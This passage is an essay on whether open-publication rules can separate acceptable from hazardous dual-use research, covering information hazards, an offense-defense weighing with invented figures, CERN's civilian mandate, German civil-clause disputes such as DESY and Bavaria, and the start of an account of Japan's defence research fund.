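# Whether open publication norms can separate acceptable from risky dual-use research

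## What a publication rule tests, and the two meanings of dual use

Many universities, laboratories and research funders judge a project partly by whether its results may be published. Under the simplest version of this rule, research is acceptable if the researchers are free to publish it and suspect if somebody else can keep it secret. The University of Wisconsin–Madison comes close to this version by refusing research on its campus if the terms forbid publication or require an outside party to approve the results first. Carnegie Mellon University counts research as "restricted" if a government has classified it (made it formally secret) or if publication must wait more than six months, and it considers restricted research inappropriate in its ordinary departments.

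Universities can apply such a publication test without condemning secret work. Carnegie Mellon separates two semi-autonomous units, the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute, from the departments its rule covers. *MIT Panel Urges Off-Campus Sites for Classified Research* reports that a faculty committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted no classified research on campus but recommended off-campus facilities where faculty could do it for national security. In these cases the test determines where the work happens and who takes part in it.

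### Civilian or military, protective or harmful

The test matters most for dual-use research. The US National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) gives two meanings of "dual use". In arms control, the term refers to technologies intended for civilian use that can also serve military purposes. In the life sciences, the distinction is between protective or beneficial uses and harmful ones, because techniques that improve human health could also help a hostile government or a terrorist group make biological weapons.

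In a letter in *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), an ethics professor at the University of Pennsylvania dates the change of meaning to 2001, when Australian researchers inadvertently created a mousepox virus that was 100 per cent lethal. That date slightly oversimplifies the history, because the term already carried a moral judgement in arms control before biologists adopted it. The earliest use that Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens could find for *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (2026) is from 1993, and that passage already contrasts "legitimate applications" with weapons of mass destruction.

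Still, the letter shows why the two meanings should be kept separate, even though military uses overlap with harmful ones and civilian uses with beneficial ones. A poxvirus that kills everyone it infects has obvious harmful uses but doubtful military ones, because an army cannot control it after release, though that might not deter an apocalyptic cult. Conversely, a drug that relieves post-traumatic stress in soldiers has a military use and is beneficial.

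Writers still often mix the two meanings. In *Concept of Dual Use*, the philosopher Seumas Miller lists three definitions: military and civilian purposes; beneficial purposes and harm through weapons of mass destruction; and beneficial purposes and harm that either involves weapons or is very large. Miller prefers the last. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) mentions both civilian and military uses and, "more broadly", beneficial and harmful ends in a single sentence. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens object that when the meanings are mixed, a description of possible uses tends to be treated as a moral judgment. One of their counterexamples is a quantum brain scanner for service personnel who may have suffered blast injuries. In *Clarifying and optimising civil, dual-use and defence research and innovation* (2026), the university association CESAER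 complains, more practically, that EU officials use the same label for legal compliance, funding design, ethical evaluation and governance at once, which confuses all four.

The publication test fits the civilian–military meaning. Sponsors and governments impose classification, outside approval and long delays, and a university can check for these conditions without knowing what a reader could do with the paper. People now also apply the test to the protective–harmful meaning, as if openness made results safer. Some AI researchers took this view in 2019, after OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2. The Pennsylvania letter contains a version of this view. Its author wants military neuroscience to be as open as possible, because much of the fear of misuse comes from ignorance of what the military has developed.

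The two meanings of dual use can lead to different conclusions about the same paper. *Guidelines for researchers on dual use and misuse of research*, a handbook for Flemish researchers, reserves "dual use" for the civilian–military question and calls harmful use "misuse". Under EU export law, a researcher needs a licence to send listed technology outside the Union, and the list covers work on anthrax and Ebola as well as lasers and navigation systems. Technology in the public domain is exempt, so an open-access paper needs no licence. However, a footnote in the handbook warns that publishing the results may still fall under the guidelines on misuse, which suggest precautions such as publishing only part of the results.

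### Control and hazard

A research project's legitimacy and its hazard are therefore separate questions. Legitimacy depends on who controls the work, meaning whether a sponsor can steer it, suppress it or keep its benefits. The hazard is what people can do with the released results. An independent university laboratory, with civilian money and complete freedom to publish, may find a way to make a pathogen spread more easily, and its paper may be dangerous. A defence ministry may classify a study of blast injuries that would harm nobody if published.

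Rees (2026), in *Defence Research in European Universities*, a paper for the League of European Research Universities, points out that once results are openly published, the source of funding no longer determines who can use them for security purposes. If a university declines defence funding and publishes the same work under a civilian grant, it stays independent of the defence ministry, but the ministry can still read the paper. Open publication is some evidence about who controls the research, but it cannot restrict the results to civilian use.

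It also matters whether researchers have a right to publish or a duty to publish. A right to publish, which Wisconsin demands, means that nobody can stop them from publishing. They can still choose not to, and a sponsor who hears the results privately may then be the only one to use them. A duty to publish, such as the one that binds CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives better assurance that no sponsor will have exclusive control of the results, but it also prevents researchers from withholding a dangerous finding.

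A habit of publishing is weaker than either. Brundage and colleagues describe machine learning as a field with strong norms of openness. But Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observe in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few of its researchers always release systems that others can run, and that many papers lack the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical and commercial reasons. Researchers can drop a habit as soon as a result becomes valuable, and the habit reveals little about what a sponsor could do if it wished.

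Rees points out that funders, rather than universities, typically make classification decisions, and that they can classify work retrospectively. Researchers who seemed to have a right to publish may therefore learn only after the work is under way that they cannot. A publication clause is most useful as a test of control when it binds the sponsor both during the project and afterwards.

### Arguments for the rule

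The first benefit of openness is scrutiny. Peers can check published results, and outsiders can see what a laboratory is working on, which they need in order to hold it to account. Neither is possible when work is closed, and a laboratory can use a stated concern for safety as a pretext for secrecy. Brundage and colleagues, who want more caution about some AI findings, warn against citing the risk of misuse to justify secrecy when the real motive is commercial advantage.

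Openness also limits one-sided gains, because a sponsor who pays for research that everybody can read gets no exclusive knowledge. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restricted release, by contrast, could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over a technology. But equal access to a paper does not give everyone an equal ability to use it. A defence ministry with laboratories, engineers and a procurement budget may get far more out of an open result than any other reader.

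Secrecy can also harm researchers' careers. A working group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2015) thought clear guidelines on classified research were particularly important for doctoral students, postdoctoral fellows and untenured faculty, because they depend on publishing in the open literature. Rees adds that promotion rules often refer explicitly to publications. A student with a secret thesis may have little to show an employer, and the MIT committee wanted no student to need a security clearance for thesis research. This argument applies whether the results are harmless or dangerous.

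The rule also suits administrators because they can check it. An officer can read a contract, find the clause on publication and count the months of delay it allows. The alternatives require much more judgement. CESAER proposes a scale of "defence-proximity", with maximum openness at the civilian end and full restriction where the aim is operational capability, and it expects experts to place each project by its nature, context and partners. Rees doubts that many universities have the expertise for case-by-case security assessment. A crude rule that an ordinary research office can apply may work better than a subtle one that it cannot. This is a strong argument where the issue is a sponsor's control, which can be traced in contracts, but a contract does not show whether the research is hazardous.

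### When publication is itself the danger

The main argument against the rule is that publication can itself cause harm. The standard term for this is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, when the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False claims do damage too, but better science can correct them, whereas the information behind an information hazard is already correct.

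Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and showing that something is possible encourages others to try it. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already published. Somebody who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to consider, and a paper that picks out the most potent ones shortens the search. Editors therefore cannot dismiss a concern just because each fact in a manuscript has appeared before, a point that mattered in the 2011–2012 dispute over two bird flu papers.

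Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is worth having. His paper only catalogues information hazards, and leaves open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. It therefore shows that publication can do harm, but not when it does.

### Weighing attackers against defenders

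*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to answer that question case by case. A publication may help attackers, who want to cause harm, and it may also help defenders, who want to prevent it. Whether misuse rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. The paper covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents or wider effects such as military instability.

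Shevlane and Dafoe start with counterfactual possession, the chance that people would have the knowledge even without publication. If attackers are likely to discover it themselves or share it with one another, publication adds little to the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe caution against considering only the most capable attacker, because many weaker groups could not reproduce a result unaided even if a state intelligence service could.

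The next factor is attackers' ability to use the result. They have to notice the paper and understand it. The paper may contain everything they need, or they may need money, equipment and skills that it can't supply. Attackers can also use defensive knowledge, as when the design of a detection system helps someone build an attack that evades it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. The zone shifts with what the researchers release. Finished code mainly helps the less skilled, while a deep scientific insight may help capable groups that could not quite have reached it.

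The same two factors count in the opposite direction for defenders. Publication gives nothing new to those who already have the knowledge. A warning helps a lot when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but little when the only way to abuse it is obvious to everyone. Its value also depends on how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem.

All that work is useless unless a fix exists. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how the system works. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks. Biologists have no vaccine against HIV, and a paper on how to make a virus that is as hard to vaccinate against might give defenders very little help. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone design a better bunker.

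Finally, the fix has to spread. A company can change its website in one place, and many programs update themselves over the internet, but locks have to be replaced by hand. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key to it, and knew of no simple and fully effective remedy except giving up the master-key system. Building owners around the world would have had to replace their locks. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Disclosure usually leads to a patch in the researcher's field, but usually not in locksmithing.

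Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the familiar argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, and the related argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose two laboratories have the same dangerous result. If each reasons that the other will publish and that its own restraint would achieve nothing, both publish and make each other's prediction true. Asking about the whole field leads them to judge the policy that their decisions create together.

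The exclusion is open to challenge. Whittlestone and Ovadya list the likelihood that another group will release the work among the reasons people doubt that restriction works. That doubt can be correct as a prediction. If a rival is certain to publish next month, one laboratory's silence delays release by a month. Shevlane and Dafoe ask what norm a field should adopt, and their question is most relevant where the researchers are few enough to coordinate. In a large and scattered field, a laboratory may follow the better norm and still prevent almost nothing.

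### An illustration with invented figures

Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula, but a calculation with invented figures shows how their factors interact. Suppose that attackers would cause 100 units of harm without publication. Publication adds harm in proportion to the chance that attackers would otherwise lack the knowledge times the chance that they can use it. It removes harm in proportion to the chance that defenders would otherwise lack the knowledge, times the chance that a fix exists, times the share of defenders who adopt it.

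| | Software flaw | Pathogen result |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers lack the knowledge | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Attackers can use it | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Harm added** | **+15** | **+18** |
| Defenders lack the knowledge | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A fix exists | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Defenders adopt the fix | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **Harm removed** | **about −50** | **−4** |
| **Net change** | **about −35** | **+14** |

Attackers gain almost the same amount in both cases. Many of them would have found the software flaw themselves, while few would have found the pathogen result and few could use it. Expected harm moves in opposite directions because of the defenders. Publishing the software flaw cuts it from 100 to about 65, while publishing the pathogen result raises it to 114. Anyone who considered only each paper's usefulness to attackers would have missed this difference.

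Whether publication increases or reduces harm depends on the estimates, not simply on whether the research is in software or biology. If only a fifth of users installed the patch, publishing the software flaw would do slightly more harm than good, which is roughly the case with the master-key locks. If the chance of an effective treatment rose from 0.1 to 0.5, publishing the pathogen result would reduce harm slightly. A biologist who expects a rival laboratory to publish anyway could use that excuse to lower the 0.9 in the first row to 0.05, which would shrink the added harm from 18 units to 1. But the rival could make the same adjustment, and the full 18 units of harm would still occur.

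The size of a publication's effect matters as well as whether the effect is good or bad. *Dual-use decision making* quotes a rough measure of danger from the ethicists Miller and Selgelid, who multiply the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. With a baseline of 10,000 units instead of 100, the same pathogen figures would add 1,400 units of harm. Nobody can measure these probabilities with much confidence before publication, and a small error in one could change the estimated harm by more than the whole benefit of a less dangerous paper.

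Even an accurate total would not be enough to decide whether to publish, because Shevlane and Dafoe count only effects on security. They leave out economic growth, scientific progress, international cooperation and civilian control over science, any of which could justify releasing a result that also helps attackers somewhat.

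## CERN and the German civil clauses

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* states that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same sentence requires CERN to publish its experimental and theoretical findings or make them generally available in some other way.

CERN's commitments to publish its results and to avoid military work reinforce each other. Because CERN publishes, it has no exclusive knowledge to offer a defence ministry, and outsiders can check that it keeps to civilian work. A laboratory with military clients would eventually be asked to keep a result secret, and CERN avoids this by turning such clients away.

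The sentence binds CERN but not its readers, so an engineer at a missile company may use any paper CERN publishes. The French text, which bars CERN from any activity "à fins militaires" (for military purposes), also concerns only the aims of CERN's own work. Neither text makes an exception for dangerous results. That probably matters little in particle physics, but a biology institute that copied the sentence would have to publish any method it found for making a virus deadlier.

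### How CERN applies the rule

John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, describes the practice in a chapter of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). The collection comes from the Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists who want public research to stay civilian. Some 12,000 external researchers from more than 100 countries do most of the scientific work at CERN. Most belong to institutes in member states, which have accepted the Convention. For the others, CERN signs cooperation agreements that let them use the results of the cooperation only for non-military purposes.

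These agreements go further than the Convention because they restrict use as well as purpose. But they bind only the partners, not other readers of the papers.

Ellis recalls two collaborations that CERN abandoned. During a visit to a possible partner, a friendly discussion turned tense and ended early after the hosts mentioned, while Ellis was briefly out of the room, that they worked on military laser systems. In the other case, CERN looked into the background of an institute that had approached it and found that the institute worked on ballistic missiles.

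CERN accepts some partners that carry out military research, provided that a fence across the campus separates the military groups from the civilian ones. Only the civilian groups may collaborate with CERN. In practice, CERN applies its rule to research groups more than to whole institutions. The fence restricts access to buildings, but military researchers can still learn ideas from their civilian colleagues and, even more easily, from CERN's publications.

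Individual visitors are harder to check. CERN counts them as personnel and expects them to follow its code of conduct, but Ellis concedes that it can hardly monitor whether they all respect its peaceful mission. His account is anecdotal, as he names no institute or country and does not say how many partners CERN has refused. Because he defends the rule, his admission about visitors is stronger evidence than his belief that CERN has always applied it strictly.

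Ellis regards the duty to publish as another significant obstacle to working with military institutes. CERN requires open access for all its papers and has recently extended the principle to software and hardware designs. When it licenses technology instead, it can choose its customers, and CERN's *ARIES AMICI workshop presentation* lists "no technology transfer for military applications" among its founding principles. Another is to put dissemination before revenue when they conflict. These principles can work against each other, because CERN cannot stop an arms company from using a design already released to everyone, even if it would refuse that company a licence.

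Open results do not guarantee open participation either. Ellis credits CERN's distance from military research with allowing it to host teams from countries hostile to each other, such as India and Pakistan or Iran and the United States. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's Council let its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes expire in 2024. The physicist Hannes Jung writes in *Wissenschaften und Krieg* that about 800 scientists had to leave. They can still read CERN's papers but can no longer take part in its experiments.

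### DESY opens to military projects

DESY, the German accelerator centre in Hamburg, had a similar commitment to civilian work. Jung quotes its guiding principles as dedicating its research to "civil and peaceful purposes". DESY also has a strong tradition of open-access publishing. In June 2024 its directorate asked whether to keep the restriction or allow military research. Jung reports that the directorate later proposed deleting the word "civil".

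In a *Der Spiegel* interview summarised in ExtremNews' *Direktorium möchte Desy für Militärforschung öffnen*, DESY's director, Helmut Dosch, argued for allowing some "security-relevant research" at DESY. He said Germany must be able to resist outside attacks to preserve its liberal democracy. DESY would support such research only in individual projects. It might, for example, use its X-ray source PETRA III to test whether a material is tough enough for armour. Dosch could not rule out research on weapons systems, but did not want DESY to become a weapons laboratory or open a military branch.

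Science4Peace@DESY, a staff group that Jung founded, started a petition against the change. The education union GEW Hamburg (2025) reported that more than 10 per cent of the staff signed in the first round, which fits ExtremNews's figures of about 300 signatures and 3,000 employees. Jung mainly argued that many people work at DESY precisely because they do not want to do military research.

Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, adds several arguments in the collection by Altmann and colleagues:

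- Military research contradicts open access, and DESY would have to restrict entry to facilities that researchers from all over the world now use.
- A laboratory with military projects attracts cyberattacks and could become a legitimate target in a war, and DESY lies in the middle of a large city.
- Foreign governments would hesitate to invest. Russia paid about 27 per cent of the construction costs of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates.

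If Germany needs more military research, Glazov would put it in dedicated facilities in less populated areas, much as the MIT committee wanted classified work off campus.

The argument about investment was already weaker than it looked, because DESY had ended its cooperation with Russia soon after the invasion. As part of its sanctions, it banned joint publications with scientists at the sanctioned institutions. A civilian laboratory with no military client had thus restricted publication for reasons of foreign policy. The argument about secrecy depends on the contract. An X-ray test of armour need not be secret, though the customer may well insist on it.

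In September 2026 DESY's directorate adopted a new guideline allowing "individual, strictly controlled projects" that are not purely civilian, as a DESY spokesman explained in Berliner Abendblatt's *Forschungszentrum Desy öffnet sich für militärische Vorhaben*. The German defence ministry and armed forces can now commission research, according to HeadTopics' *DESY öffnet sich für Militärforschung*, a summary of a local newspaper's report. Employees may refuse to work on a particular project if they do so in writing. They need not give a reason and should suffer no disadvantage.

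The right to refuse partly answers Jung's point about conscience. The spokesman also described strict vetting and reliable partners, but did not mention a right to publish. Unless the guideline guarantees one, each contract will determine whether the ministry can keep the results to itself. Ellis thought CERN could perhaps keep working with DESY if a fence separated its military projects from the rest, but feared the fence would change the laboratory for the worse.

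### The clauses and what they require

DESY's old principle was one of many German civil clauses, in which a university or institute promises to work only for civilian or peaceful purposes. Altmann and colleagues count more than 70 universities and research institutions with such clauses and trace the first to the Technical University of Berlin in 1946. The university's predecessor had taken part in V2 rocket research, and the occupying powers banned military research when the university reopened under its new name. A nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe adopted a clause in 1956, also under Allied pressure. The Science Council of Japan made a comparable pledge in 1950.

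Other writers date the first clause differently. Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran (2026), in *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung*, place it in Kiel in 1665, while taz's *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* places it in Bremen in 1986. They disagree partly about what counts as a civil clause, since Berlin's began as an order from the occupiers, whereas the University of Bremen chose its own.

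The clauses also differ in strength. WNOZ's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* compares universities in Hesse. At Geisenheim, which specialises in wine, food and horticulture, research has exclusively civil and peaceful purposes. Frankfurt's clause also commits research and teaching to "civil and peaceful purposes", but leaves open how researchers should pursue them. The Technical University of Darmstadt treats its clause as an ethical guide and does not exclude military research in principle.

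None of these clauses requires publication. They concern the purpose of research, so a secret project with a peaceful purpose would satisfy them. CERN's Convention is an exception because it both restricts the purpose of research and requires publication. Some state laws do mention the spread of results, but as a possible source of harm. In Saxony-Anhalt, universities must consider what could follow if others distribute and use their findings. MOPO's *Streit um Hochschulgesetz* quotes a draft law in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania that asks universities to reflect on the effects of their research "and its dissemination". The state government adds that the draft does not exclude military research.

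The lack of a publication requirement matters because people can interpret "peaceful" broadly. Bremen wrote its clause into state law in 2015, limiting research there to peaceful purposes. According to taz, satellite research with military uses and a professorship funded by the defence contractor OHB still counted as peaceful. So did direct cooperation with the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, on the argument that a defensive army serves peace.

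A secret contract in Dresden shows what a publication requirement could add. The Technical University of Dresden has committed itself to high ethical standards and to shaping a peaceful world. taz's *Rüstungsforschung an Hochschulen* reports that a professor there examined a drone engine for the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. The engine powers Elbit's largest drone, which the company advertises for both fighting forest fires and carrying out attacks. A clear majority of the university's advisory commission on responsible research opposed the project, but the leadership approved it anyway. The student council learned of it only from leaked documents, and the leadership filed a criminal complaint over the leak.

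It is much easier to recognise a contract that keeps results secret than to agree on whether research on that engine is peaceful. Under a rule like CERN's, the university would have had to renegotiate or refuse the contract, whatever anyone thought of the drone.

But a duty to publish would not catch every contribution to weapons. Jung gives the example of Ultrasat, an astronomy satellite for which DESY and Israel's Weizmann Institute are developing a wide-angle camera. Elbit and Israel Aerospace Industries also take part. A former project leader at DESY suspects that Elbit could adapt the camera technology for reconnaissance satellites, though no such transfer is documented. If the suspicion is correct, Elbit would gain the know-how by helping to build the instrument, and publishing the astronomical results would neither prevent nor reveal this.

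### A conflict between two academic freedoms

The legal dispute is over whose freedom a civil clause protects. Article 5 of the German constitution guarantees freedom of research. A professor can invoke it to accept a defence contract, while a university can cite its own autonomy to decline one. Rees describes both as legitimate appeals to the same principle, but adds that German universities must meet a high bar to justify restricting individual researchers.

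A Bavarian law of July 2024 permits the military use of research results and forbids universities to restrict research to civilian uses. Under the law, universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr, and must do so if the state's science ministry, at the Bundeswehr's request, finds it necessary for national security. *Bayerns Weg zur Förderung der Bundeswehr* (Verfassungsblog, January 2025) raises two constitutional objections: the law interferes with universities' right to write their own statutes, and Bavaria may not have the power to legislate on defence.

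The second objection succeeded in part. On 3 March 2026 the Bavarian Constitutional Court upheld the general instruction to cooperate but struck down compulsory cooperation, because only the federal government may legislate on national defence. The court dismissed the challenge to the ban on civil clauses as inadmissible, according to its press release, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*. Only a holder of the right to academic self-government, such as a university, could claim that the ban violated that right, and none had joined the trade union and many individuals who brought the case.

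The court left the ban in force without deciding whether the state may override a university's autonomy in this way, though Brosius and colleagues write that it confirmed the ban. The court read the provision as only stopping a university from using a civil clause to prevent the owner of an invention from putting it to military use. On this reading, the armed forces may not take other people's results without permission. The court therefore held that the ban increases the individual researcher's freedom.

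In Bremen, the same argument threatens the civil clause itself. The state's science minister, Henrike Müller, had proposed putting the clause into law in 2015. She later commissioned a legal opinion on it from the law professor Volker Epping, who concluded in July 2026 that it was unconstitutional. Two parties, the CDU and the FDP, plan to sue, and Müller now calls the clause outdated. Taz notes that Epping is also president of the University of Hanover, which already does military research. This is a reason to read his opinion critically, but it doesn't show that his conclusion is wrong.

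The University of Kassel changed its civil clause without a court ruling. In an October 2026 ballot, 82 per cent of the students who voted wanted to keep the existing clause, according to taz's *Zivilklauseln unter Druck*. The university's senate nevertheless removed the reference to civilian purposes, as Deutschlandfunk's *Änderung der Grundordnung* (2026) reported on 4 November. Under the new text, researchers should contribute to peaceful coexistence and be aware that civilian benefits are hard to separate from potentially military ones. A university spokesman justified the change by saying that hybrid warfare makes the two harder to tell apart.

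Frankfurt is keeping its civil clause, but its spokesman says the constitution gives researchers a wide choice of subjects, which a university's own rules cannot restrict. If he is right, the clause is probably safe from legal challenge because it cannot stop anyone from doing military research. A publication requirement might be easier to defend than an enforceable civil clause, because it would leave researchers free to study military subjects and rule out only contracts that keep the results secret.

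### Risks that a civil clause misses

Even an enforceable civil clause would leave out many dangerous projects. The Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research, which the German Research Foundation and the national academy Leopoldina founded in 2014, considers the clauses too narrow for this reason. Sonja Brentjes reports in the collection by Altmann and colleagues that the committee sees civil clauses as tools for restricting military research, which do not cover broader dual-use problems in fields such as biotechnology, artificial intelligence and psychology. The committee also warns that some clauses may conflict with freedom of research, depending on their wording and legal status.

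The committee's concerns came from biology. In the interview *Militärforschung* (2026), its co-chair Britta Siegmund traces the public debate to 2012 and two papers on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. A civilian virologist doing this work with public money and for a medical purpose would comply with Frankfurt's clause. If they published the full method, they would also comply with CERN's sentence.

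The committee relies instead on researchers, who know their projects best, and on local ethics commissions that advise them. These commissions can consider harm to life, health, freedom or the environment, regardless of who funds the work. Germany has 122 of them, but Brosius and colleagues report that the committee itself considers them understaffed and not yet firmly established. They may also lack power, as when the leadership in Dresden overruled its advisory commission. Brentjes sees no need to choose between the two approaches and thinks universities could make civil clauses part of this wider review.

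### Why the source of money is a weak boundary

Many universities try to avoid these judgements by looking at who pays. They refuse money from a defence ministry and accept it from a civilian agency. Rees considers this unreliable as a matter of principle. To explain why, he distinguishes three domains of dual use:

- **Legal:** export control law lists particular technologies and materials, and universities can check whether their work is on the list.
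- **Strategic:** defence planners consider a much wider range of research relevant to security, although no law controls it. Work on semiconductor supply chains or social media algorithms may belong here.
- **Prospective:** almost any knowledge may one day find a security use that nobody expected.

The legal domain is narrow and fairly clear, and the prospective domain is too wide to govern. Universities struggle most with the strategic domain, where the law gives little guidance but security agencies have money and a strong interest. Civilian funders increasingly support the same subjects for security reasons, so a civilian grant does not prove the research has a civilian aim. Rees asks whether a university that accepts AI safety work from a civilian agency, but declines identical work from a defence agency, is keeping a principled distance or only making a gesture.

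A defence ministry can read published results whether or not it funded them, but its funding can still affect which questions researchers ask. Rees himself warns that a university may accept money for cybersecurity or pandemic preparedness and then find that each new round of funding focuses more on defence. By then it has secure buildings and specialised staff whose jobs depend on the next grant. A university may therefore have good reason to refuse defence money even if the money comes with no secrecy requirements.

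Rees points out that defence research usually operates outside the norms of open publication. Sponsors may restrict the results, classify them or share them only with allies. He says this also applies to projects under the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for military research and development. If money for such projects replaces money for open research, the public loses knowledge that both civilian and military inventors might have built on.

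Retrospective classification makes the boundary even less reliable. Rees suggests that a machine learning method for medical images might attract controls because it also helps with reconnaissance, and that governments might classify studies of behaviour change because they are useful in information warfare. He documents no actual cases, so his paper does not show how often this happens.

CESAER, the association of universities of science and technology, starts from the same difficulty and proposes its scale of "defence proximity". In CESAER's *A dual-use research & innovation framework for Europe* (2026), three examples illustrate the scale:

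| Defence proximity | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | No restrictions on the flow of people, information and materials |
| 50 per cent | Selective restrictions in proportion to the risk |
| 95 per cent | Full security restrictions |

The percentages are only illustrations, and experts would judge each case. CESAER prefers this approach to the usual scale of technological maturity because a technology can be ready for the market and still have little to do with defence.

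A university applying the publication test judges a project by whether its researchers may publish, whereas under CESAER's scheme experts first assess the project and then decide how open it should be. This avoids treating every secret as proof of military control, but it gives the experts wide discretion in the middle of the scale, where Rees's strategic domain largely falls. The scale also measures closeness to defence rather than danger, so a risky virus experiment with no military partner could score 5 per cent and receive maximum openness.

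### The EU's civil-only rule

The EU has so far separated civilian from military research mainly by programme. Horizon Europe, its current research programme, funds civilian research, while the European Defence Fund pays for military projects. In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper on increasing support for dual-use research. Altmann and colleagues report that the Commission went further in its defence white paper of March 2025, announcing that the European Innovation Council, which funds new technologies and companies under Horizon Europe, would invest in dual-use technology.

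The rule for the next programme, FP10, was still under discussion in March 2026. CESAER wanted FP10 to keep its civil focus and the defence fund's successor to remain separate. It expected a merger to slow progress in both areas. Research could move from FP10 to the defence programme once its defence relevance rose above the lowest levels. CESAER also asked the Commission to state in its calls for proposals, where feasible, whether export controls were likely to apply.

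This position differs from a civil clause, because many of CESAER's members do defence research and the association wants more money for it. CESAER defends a civil programme mainly because open collaboration produces better science there. Germany's university rectors used to defend the separation of civilian and military research more firmly. In 2024 they objected that funders had no workable definition of dual-use research, and feared more bureaucracy and a loss of partners outside Europe. Brosius and colleagues report that in April 2026 the rectors supported closer links between the two, as long as universities kept their autonomy.

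### The defenders' reply

Supporters of civil clauses accept much of what Rees writes about published results. Jürgen Scheffran, a researcher at Hamburg University and a member of the Science4Peace Forum, concedes that the clauses cannot rule out the military relevance of civilian research, but defends them because they raise the barriers to military research and strengthen peaceful alternatives. Brosius and colleagues even write approvingly of the traditional arrangement, in which military experts took what they needed from open civilian research and universities avoided secrecy and crises of conscience. They want to keep the armed forces from directing the research, and they can pursue that aim even though the armed forces read the papers.

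FONAS, an association of German-speaking scientists who study disarmament and international security, argued in a February 2025 statement that without civil clauses each scientist would have to decide alone whether to accept military work, while grants and careers increasingly favoured it. This is a serious objection to case-by-case judgement, because a doctoral student can more easily refuse a project by pointing to a university rule than by challenging a supervisor. DESY's new right of refusal gives its staff some protection but still leaves the decision to the individual.

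FONAS also expects confidentiality rules to drive away foreign researchers, who make up almost a quarter of natural science staff at German universities. The Science4Peace Forum adds that civil clauses give universities a standard they can apply to partners in any country, including China, Israel and the United States. CERN's history partly supports this argument, although its exclusion of Russian institutes shows that a civilian mission does not always keep politics out. A particle physics laboratory can also refuse military partners more easily than an engineering faculty whose graduates and industrial sponsors work in defence.

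The defenders are least convincing on dangerous civilian research. Brosius and colleagues write that researchers must publish all results so that others can check them. They also endorse the ethics commissions, which are meant to consider the harm a result could do. They do not explain what should happen if a commission finds that publication itself would cause the harm.

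## Japan's defence ministry research fund

In 2015, Japan's defence ministry began to fund research that might improve military equipment and let the researchers publish their results. Most German civil clauses, by contrast, restrict the purpose of research and don't address publication. Japanese universities had to decide whether the freedom to publish made military money acceptable.

The Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), the part of the ministry that develops and buys equipment, runs the fund. The Japan Times puts its first budget at ¥300 million, or $2.7 million. The ministry's overview, *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要*, shows that the budget jumped to ¥11 billion in fiscal 2017 and has been roughly ¥10 billion a year since. The largest grants pay up to ¥2 billion over five years, and the smallest ¥13 million a year.

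*防衛省によるデュアルユース技術取り込みのための新たな仕組み「安全保障技術研究推進制度」の創設について* (Asonuma, 2015), written by an ATLA official, describes how the first round worked. The ministry is the intended end user, so its engineers proposed the research themes with future equipment in mind. The 28 themes included aircraft the size of insects or small birds, engines for flight above Mach 5, and materials that reflect less light and fewer radio waves. Ministry staff scored the proposals by their relation to the ministry's research, and outside experts then scored their scientific merit. Nine of 109 proposals won grants, including a hypersonic engine from Japan's space agency and a nanofibre sheet from Toyohashi University of Technology that absorbs toxic gases.

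An ATLA engineer, usually from the laboratory that had suggested the theme, then became the project's programme officer. The officer followed the project's progress, gave advice if it lagged, and worked with the researchers towards a military application. Contracts ran for a year at a time, and ATLA could revise or stop a project after consulting the outside experts.

### The four promises

In 2015 ATLA promised publication only "in principle". Asonuma gives two practical reasons for allowing publication. Basic research improves when experts can debate it openly, so the ministry gets more out of published results. Good researchers also build their careers on papers and would avoid a fund that restricted publication. A military sponsor can therefore favour openness out of self-interest.

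The early contracts still gave ATLA some control over publication. The secretariat of the Science Council of Japan, the body that represents the country's scientists, compared the old and new terms in *安全保障技術研究推進制度 委託契約事務処理要領（契約書の様式等含む）の改訂点について* (2017). Under the October 2015 version, researchers could publish but had to check the content with ATLA first. The accompanying rules also required ATLA's written consent, which it could not refuse without good reason.

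A committee of the Council questioned ATLA officials about the fund on 18 November 2016. On 22 December, in *安全保障技術研究推進制度の運営について* (2016), ATLA cited those questions and announced three promises:

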